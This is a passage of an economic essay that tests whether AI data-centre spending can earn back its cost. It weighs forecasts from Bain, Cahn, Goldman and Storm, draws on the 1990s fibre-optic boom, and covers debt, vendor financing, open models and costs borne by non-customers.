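A better test of the 25% is what the equipment has to earn. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, which is close to Bain's, has worldwide AI investment rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The total over the six years is $7.6 trillion, of which about $6.8 trillion comes after 2026. Assuming a five-year life and a 10% return, the equipment bought from 2027 to 2031 would need to yield about $1.8 trillion a year once it was all in use.

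Revenue of $6 trillion would therefore leave $4.2 trillion a year for electricity, staff, research and other running costs, or for returns well above 10%. That seems a lot for a business whose main cost is equipment. If running costs were half of revenue, the industry would need about $3.6 trillion a year in revenue.

Bain's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Its $1.8 trillion market would only just pay for the equipment, with nothing left to run it, so spending on this scale seems to need either new markets or much larger existing ones. But the shortfall would be $1.8 trillion, less than half of Bain's figure, and would shrink further if chips lasted longer than five years.

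Bain suggests looking for the missing revenue in search, self-driving vehicles and drones, robotics, and new products such as medicines. Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) likewise urges companies to do more with AI than raise labour productivity on existing tasks. Bain has an interest in that advice because its business includes helping clients find new products. Search is an odd item on the list because Alphabet already earns about $250 billion a year from search and related services. Some of Alphabet's spending may protect that revenue from competitors rather than add to it.

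Bain made the same calculation a year earlier. *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Bain expected annual spending to reach $500 billion by 2030, which would require $2 trillion of revenue. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the shortfall at $800 billion. Bain assumed in both years that spending would equal 25% of revenue, so the required revenue tripled only because the spending forecast tripled, with the date moving from 2030 to 2031. Because the forecast changed so much in a year, it is weak evidence for a claim about 2031.

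### Lifetime revenue, profit and present value

Other well-known figures measure something different from these, although they look comparable. The venture investor David Cahn calculates in *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) that the data centres built in a single year need $1.5 trillion of revenue. He takes Nvidia's data-centre chip sales at the rate expected for the end of 2026, doubles them to cover the rest of the data centre, and doubles them again so that the cloud company and the AI company together keep a 50% margin. As a check, he doubles the roughly $750 billion of capital spending expected in 2026 and gets the same answer.

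Cahn's $1.5 trillion is revenue over the life of the equipment. Spread over five years, it comes to $300 billion a year, a twentieth of Bain's $6 trillion. Most of the difference is because Bain's figure covers the whole industry in 2031, after years of larger purchases, while Cahn's covers one year's purchases. The rest comes from the margin, since Cahn in effect treats capital spending as 50% of revenue. Recovering the $750 billion of capital spending over five years with a 10% return takes almost $1 trillion, so $1.5 trillion in revenue is enough if running costs take no more than about a third of it.

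Cahn has repeated this calculation since September 2023, when the result was $200 billion. He now puts the total for everything built since ChatGPT's launch at about $3 trillion. He thinks coding tools, and Anthropic's rapid growth in particular, have made it clearer how the industry could earn the money.

Some estimates use profit, which is a much harder test than revenue. Thesis Lab's *hyperscaler AI capex may exceed monetizable revenue*, an investment note, attributes to Goldman Sachs an estimate that spending $500 billion a year would require about $1 trillion of extra annual profit to justify it. A 10% return would require far less, about $160 billion a year in profit after depreciation, once the companies had spent at that rate for five years on assets that last five years. The $1 trillion makes sense only if investors expect much more than 10%, as they might from companies that have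 been extremely profitable. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman's stock-market analysts expected in January 2026 that the profit needed to justify the spending would not appear that year.

Economists at the same bank had reached a more favourable result three months earlier by starting from AI's benefits. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues estimated that productivity gains in the United States would bring the owners of capital extra revenue with a present value of $8 trillion, within a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, as Fortune (2025) reports. Present value is what future money is worth today. At a 10% return, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 39 cents now.

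The $8 trillion is slightly more than the $7.6 trillion that Lee and Greenbaum expect the world to spend from 2026 to 2031. This comparison understates the gains relative to the spending, because the $8 trillion covers one country and is discounted to today, while the $7.6 trillion is worldwide and undiscounted. However, the $8 trillion also includes the gains of every business that uses AI, and data-centre owners will receive only part of those gains.

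## Arguments over whether the spending is justified

The companies that build data centres may or may not get their money back. Their profit or loss doesn't show whether the world gains more from the data centres than it spends on them, because most of the gains and some of the costs go to other people.

An AI investment's profit can differ from its benefit to society. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, and its customers pay $8 billion over the years for help worth $25 billion to them. Ignoring running costs, the investors lose $2 billion, but society gains $15 billion. Now suppose another company spends $10 billion on AI that wins customers from a rival without serving them any better. If its profits, before subtracting that spending, rise by $13 billion and the rival's fall by the same amount, its investors make $3 billion but society loses $10 billion.

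### The fibre-optic boom

In the late 1990s, telecom companies rushed to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the ground grew fivefold, according to Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies communications networks. Industry officials said the internet was doubling every 90 days, or growing about 16-fold a year. The Richmond Fed reports that it was doubling about once a year.

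Investors in fibre networks lost heavily. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reported that companies had laid more than $90 billion worth of fibre in four years, of which Merrill Lynch estimated only 2.6% was in use. Telecom companies owed $650 billion. Shares in Corning, which made the fibre, fell from over $100 in October 2000 to around $2 two years later, according to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*.

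Customers did much better. Deseret News reported that the price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001. If a company would have bought the line anyway, its $10.2 million saving was matched by the owner's loss. The gain to society came from new customers. A university that valued such a line at $5 million, for example, would not have bought one in 1999, but at $1.8 million it could use fibre that would otherwise have sat idle.

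Odlyzko points out that total revenue from telecom services kept rising while equipment suppliers collapsed. Optics & Photonics News' *OSA Centennial Snapshots* puts the losses in the trillion-dollar range but credits the technology of those years with laying the groundwork for the global internet. Society may well have gained overall, although nobody has shown that it gained from every cable. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, a discussion among network engineers, one participant had the impression that much of the fibre from around 2000 went unused because better fibre came on the market.

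Chips become outdated much faster than fibre-optic cable, so if the AI boom ends in a glut, users will have only a few years to benefit from cheap computing before the equipment is obsolete. The buildings and power connections will last longer.

### The case for the spending

Data-centre owners have more customers than they can serve, unlike the fibre owners of 2001. Anthropic, for example, has turned to expensive short-term contracts to get enough computing. However, the shortage exists at today's prices, some of which are too low to last. OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, so its investors are paying for part of the demand. Anthropic's demand is more convincing, since its customers pay it considerably more than it spends on computing.

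Google's quarterly cloud revenue also doubled in a year, to about $31 billion in the third quarter, which adds roughly $60 billion a year. If half of that goes on running costs, $30 billion remains. Alphabet needs about $24 billion a year to earn a 10% return over five years on everything it bought in 2025, so the extra cloud revenue would be enough, even though some of the equipment serves search and advertising instead. But Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and its cloud revenue would have to grow by roughly another 85% to earn the same return on that.

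In *US CSP leaders keep capex growth as AI monetization deepens*, an article for the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, Lee (2026) argues that fears of a bubble depend on whether companies can make money from their AI investments and whether they will keep raising their spending. Lee answers yes to both, based on Google, Microsoft and Meta. Only the first answer helps justify the spending, because rising spending shows that the companies are confident, as the telecom companies were, but not that they are right.

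The largest companies can also pay for much of the construction themselves. JPMorgan expects their operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before capital spending, to exceed $900 billion in 2027, according to Estrada. That would cover about four-fifths of the $1.1 trillion it expects them to spend. This makes bankruptcy unlikely, but most of the cash comes from older businesses such as search, advertising and retail, so it doesn't show that the new spending is a good investment.

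Better models should increase sales by making AI useful for more kinds of work, as coding agents have already done. But rivals' models improve as well, so some of the money spent on better models only keeps existing customers from leaving.

The most optimistic arguments rely on markets that barely exist yet. Bain & Company's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) forecasts that AI will spread from office work into factories, through robots, and into hospitals and drug research. It predicts $2.2 trillion of new profits from innovation by 2035, twice what Bain expects companies to keep from productivity gains. Bain assigns $1.5 trillion of the $4.7 trillion to a group that includes chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and energy suppliers. The report doesn't make clear whether these are yearly sums or totals for the decade. Profits of $1.5 trillion a year would easily justify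 the spending, but the same total spread over nine years would be a poor return.

A chip that Microsoft installs in 2026 will probably be obsolete before a market for household robots develops, so it has to earn back its cost from services that customers want now. *Russell's Teapot* (Storm, 2026) shows how wrong forecasts about new technology can be by citing Elon Musk's 2013 statement that cars should be able to drive themselves for 90% of miles within three years. Research could bring in money sooner because it needs no new machines on the roads, though new drugs still have to go through trials.

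### Storm's calculation

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued that AI investment is a bubble in an April 2026 paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. His is one of the most detailed arguments for that view, and one of the most angrily written. Its central calculation concerns the return to society rather than to investors.

Storm starts from an estimate by the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will add at most 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. If the economy grows by 2.0% a year instead of 1.8%, it produces an extra $2.9 trillion in total by 2035. Storm compares this with planned capital spending of $4.5 trillion and concludes that the return will be negative.

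The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the growth rate of 0.2. The table repeats the calculation with other rates, including those that follow from Acemoglu's forecast and from Aghion and Bunel's.

| Extra growth each year | Extra US output by 2035 (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | $1.0 trillion |
| 0.2 points (Storm) | $2.9 trillion |
| 0.3 points | $4.4 trillion |
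| 0.68 points (Aghion and Bunel) | $10.1 trillion |

An extra 0.3 points a year would roughly match the spending, and economists cannot forecast a decade of growth that precisely.

The comparison is also uneven. Storm counts benefits only in the United States, while the companies sell computing worldwide. He measures the benefits in 2017 dollars and apparently the spending in current ones. Correcting for inflation would raise the benefits from $2.9 trillion to about $3.8 trillion. He stops counting in 2035, when AI would be adding more than $500 billion a year to output, although companies would have to keep replacing equipment to sustain that. His figures also leave out most of what people gain from free assistants at home.

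Storm's figure of $4.5 trillion now looks far too low, since four companies plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026, and correcting it would help his argument. His conclusion could still be right, but this calculation doesn't establish it.

### Storm's survey evidence

Storm writes that around 80% of 6,000 firms "actively using generative AI" saw no effect on employment or productivity. He cites the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but its results cover all firms, including those that don't use AI. The figure probably comes from an earlier summary in which Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80% of all firms reported no effect. The mistake makes little difference, because the share was also above 80% among firms that used AI.

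Storm's argument is harder to reconcile with the executives' forecast that AI would raise productivity by nearly 0.5 points a year, more than twice the rate he calculated. The executives may be too optimistic, but someone who relies on their view of the past should at least explain why their forecasts deserve less trust.

Storm also says that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots delivered zero return. This widely repeated figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a research project at MIT. Its researchers found that 60% of organisations had considered AI systems built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. The other 95% includes all those that never tried such a system. (MIT NANDA's own summary also describes the 5% as a share of pilots, so the confusion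 didn't start with Storm.)

The researchers counted a system as a success if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, but no one measured the return. They describe their figures as only "directionally accurate" because the figures come from interviews rather than company accounts.

General chatbots did far better than custom AI projects, with about 83% of pilots leading to adoption. Staff at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI tools for work, though only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. One lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a tool for analysing contracts, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. However, MIT NANDA also found that chatbots mostly helped individuals and had little visible effect on profits. The report is therefore reasonable evidence that custom AI projects often fail, but it provides little evidence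 against AI assistants.

Storm also says that workers waste eight hours a week, or 51 working days a year, cleaning up after AI. He cites a survey by the software company WalkMe, which described the 51 days as time lost to "technology friction", a term that could cover problems with any software.

### How long chips stay useful

Storm argues that AI chips have a useful life of only two to three years, while the big companies spread the cost over about six. If he is right, the companies are understating their costs and will eventually have to report large losses on equipment that no longer earns enough.

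His evidence on breakdowns doesn't support this. He reports that Meta's chips failed at a rate of 9% a year. At that rate, about 75% would still work after three years and 57% after six. Heavy use may wear them out faster as they age, but most chips that companies retire after three years will be obsolete rather than broken.

Obsolescence is a more serious worry. While computing is scarce, owners have reason to keep older chips running alongside new ones. A glut would remove that reason and could shorten the lives of all the older chips at once, so the assumption that chips last six years may be fair during the boom but badly wrong after it.

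Data-centre projects do face delays. Storm reports that builders have started work on only a third of the data centres announced in the United States. He also repeats a claim that most of the chips Nvidia sells sit in storage for two to four years waiting for a data centre, but cloud revenue could hardly be growing so fast if that were true. Delays are expensive for a company that already owns the chips. For the industry as a whole, however, slow construction makes a fibre-style glut less likely, and a cancelled project loses far less money than a finished one without customers.

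### Borrowed money

JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion it thinks the world will spend on AI by 2030. Loans now cover more than 85% of a project's cost on average. On a $1 billion data centre, the owner might put in $150 million and borrow the rest. If the building and equipment lose more than 15% of their value before the owner has repaid any of the loan, they are worth less than the debt.

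JPMorgan takes these high ratios as a sign of good credit conditions and of the value lenders see in the projects. The ratios also leave lenders with little protection if the projects turn out to be worth less than lenders expected. JPMorgan's analysts describe the borrowing as a choice that companies can reverse later. This is plausible for Alphabet or Microsoft, but less so for a company whose only asset is a half-empty data centre.

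Storm reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. Oracle is in the weakest position because its debt is more than four times its shareholders' equity and it depends heavily on a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. The other companies' debt is less than 40% of their equity. Storm accepts that the largest companies could survive writing off their data centres. The risk is therefore greatest for Oracle, for smaller data-centre operators, and for the insurers and pension funds that lend to them.

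Debt determines who bears the loss if a data centre's customers don't appear. It can spread that loss to people who never chose to invest in AI, though it doesn't make the data centre any less useful.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Storm, OpenAI also promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services and to buy a large amount of computing from Nvidia. Some of Amazon's and Nvidia's money will therefore return to them as sales.

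Suppose a chipmaker invests $30 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, and those chips cost $10 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $30 billion in sales and $20 billion in profit, though no money has come in from anyone else. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares in its customer. This may be an excellent deal if the AI company succeeds, but if it fails, the chipmaker writes off $30 billion, which erases the $20 billion profit and leaves a $10 billion loss.

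Such deals are a normal way to help a promising customer grow, but they make sales a poor measure of demand. Revenue from customers outside these deals is a better measure. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year at current rates, mostly from businesses with no stake in either company. That is far too much for the whole boom to be an illusion, but far less than data-centre owners are spending.

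### Cheap open models

When a company publishes its model for anyone to download, any cloud company can run it and compete on price. Storm reports that several Chinese open models have coding ability similar to that of the best American models at a fraction of the price, and predicts a price war that American AI companies can't win.

He supports this by claiming that Chinese open models' share of "global AI usage" grew from about 1% to 67% by March 2026. His source is OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models. Its figures don't include people who use ChatGPT directly or businesses that buy straight from Anthropic, and its customers probably care more about price than most AI users.

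Price competition has arrived and Anthropic has cut its prices, but its revenue has kept growing quickly. Storm also repeats an estimate that Anthropic spends between $3 and $20 for every dollar of revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 the company's entire spending on computing was 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

Cheap models threaten AI developers more than data-centre owners, because open models also need computing power. Storm himself expects Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to come out as the winners. They would lose only if the cheaper models needed so much less computing that total demand for it fell despite growing use. Users would benefit from a price war.

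### Who keeps the gains

Competition of this kind has usually passed the benefits of new technology on to customers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators' profits from innovation, beyond an ordinary return on their capital, came to about 2.2% of the total gain to society between 1948 and 2001. Innovators kept about 7% at first, but this share shrank over time.

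If AI created gains of $1 trillion a year, this average would imply extra profit of only about $22 billion a year. Data centres could still avoid losses, because this profit is on top of the ordinary return on investment. If the claims adjuster's supplier charges her $30 a month and spends $25 to serve her, it keeps $5 of the $160 benefit, or about 3%, and still covers its costs. Nordhaus's result is a warning mainly for investors who pay high share prices in the hope of exceptional profits.

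NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of the study, describes how badly wrong such hopes can be. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era companies could have kept 90% of the gains from a burst of productivity growth, they would have been worth about $6 trillion more. Their market value rose by nearly that much from 1995 to 2000. If value rises in proportion to the share kept, keeping 2.2% would have justified an increase of only about $150 billion.

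AI companies could do better than this average. Few firms can afford to train the best models, and those that own data centres, popular software and cloud services can profit in several ways. If an AI system can replace a worker entirely, its supplier might also charge much of the worker's wage, unless a rival offers something similar for less. Rivals usually do at present, so there is little sign yet that AI developers will keep an unusually large share.

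### Spending to keep up with rivals

Storm attributes the heavy spending mostly to fear of missing out. But if customers get most of the gains, the spending may still be quite rational for each company, even when it is excessive for all of them together.

Suppose two companies each make $50 billion from a market they share equally, and each can spend $20 billion on AI. If only one spends, it wins enough customers to make $80 billion, which leaves it with $60 billion after the cost and its rival with $20 billion. If both spend, they still split the market equally and keep $30 billion each. Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, but if both spend, each ends up $20 billion worse off than if neither had.

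Society still gains if the contest gives customers product improvements worth more than $40 billion, even though both companies regret the spending. The money is wasted if the AI only helps each company persuade the other's customers to switch.

Actual spending includes both kinds. Bain & Company expects $1.3 trillion of its $4.7 trillion to be existing profit that moves from some companies to others. Bain also warns that a company two years behind "cannot buy its way back". That belief drives such a race, and it also brings work to consultants like Bain. Stock markets can strengthen the motive to spend. JPMorgan gives an example in which a $15 million investment in data-centre capacity raises a company's market value by $25 million. A gain like that gives a chief executive a reason to build before any customer has paid.

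### Costs for people who are not customers

Data centres can raise electricity bills for people who never use AI. Suppose a utility with a million households builds power lines and a plant for a new data centre and has to recover $120 million a year. If the data centre pays only $72 million of that, the households pay the other $48 million, or $4 a month each. If the data centre closes after five years, the households could have to pay most of the $120 million a year for decades. Regulators can prevent this by making the data centre pay its full cost and guarantee in advance that it will pay. A data centre that pays more than its full cost would lower other people's bills, because it would help pay for the existing grid.

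Some of the harm AI companies cause is not reflected in the prices they charge. Storm reports that Musk's company xAI ran 35 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre without an air permit, and that the federal environmental regulator concluded in January 2026 that this was illegal. The neighbours breathe the exhaust whether or not they use xAI's chatbot. Programs that collect text for AI companies have also overloaded public-interest websites. The news site openDemocracy has repeatedly gone offline because of them and has had to pay for defences.

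Storm describes many more such harms, including fake citations in court filings and large numbers of poor scientific papers, but puts no total value on them. He also includes the time that companies' own staff spend correcting AI's mistakes. That time should already lower measured output per hour at those companies, so subtracting it from measured productivity gains would count it twice. But AI companies can leave pollution, higher household bills and damage to other people's websites out of their accounts, so a project that makes money for its investors may still do society more harm than good.
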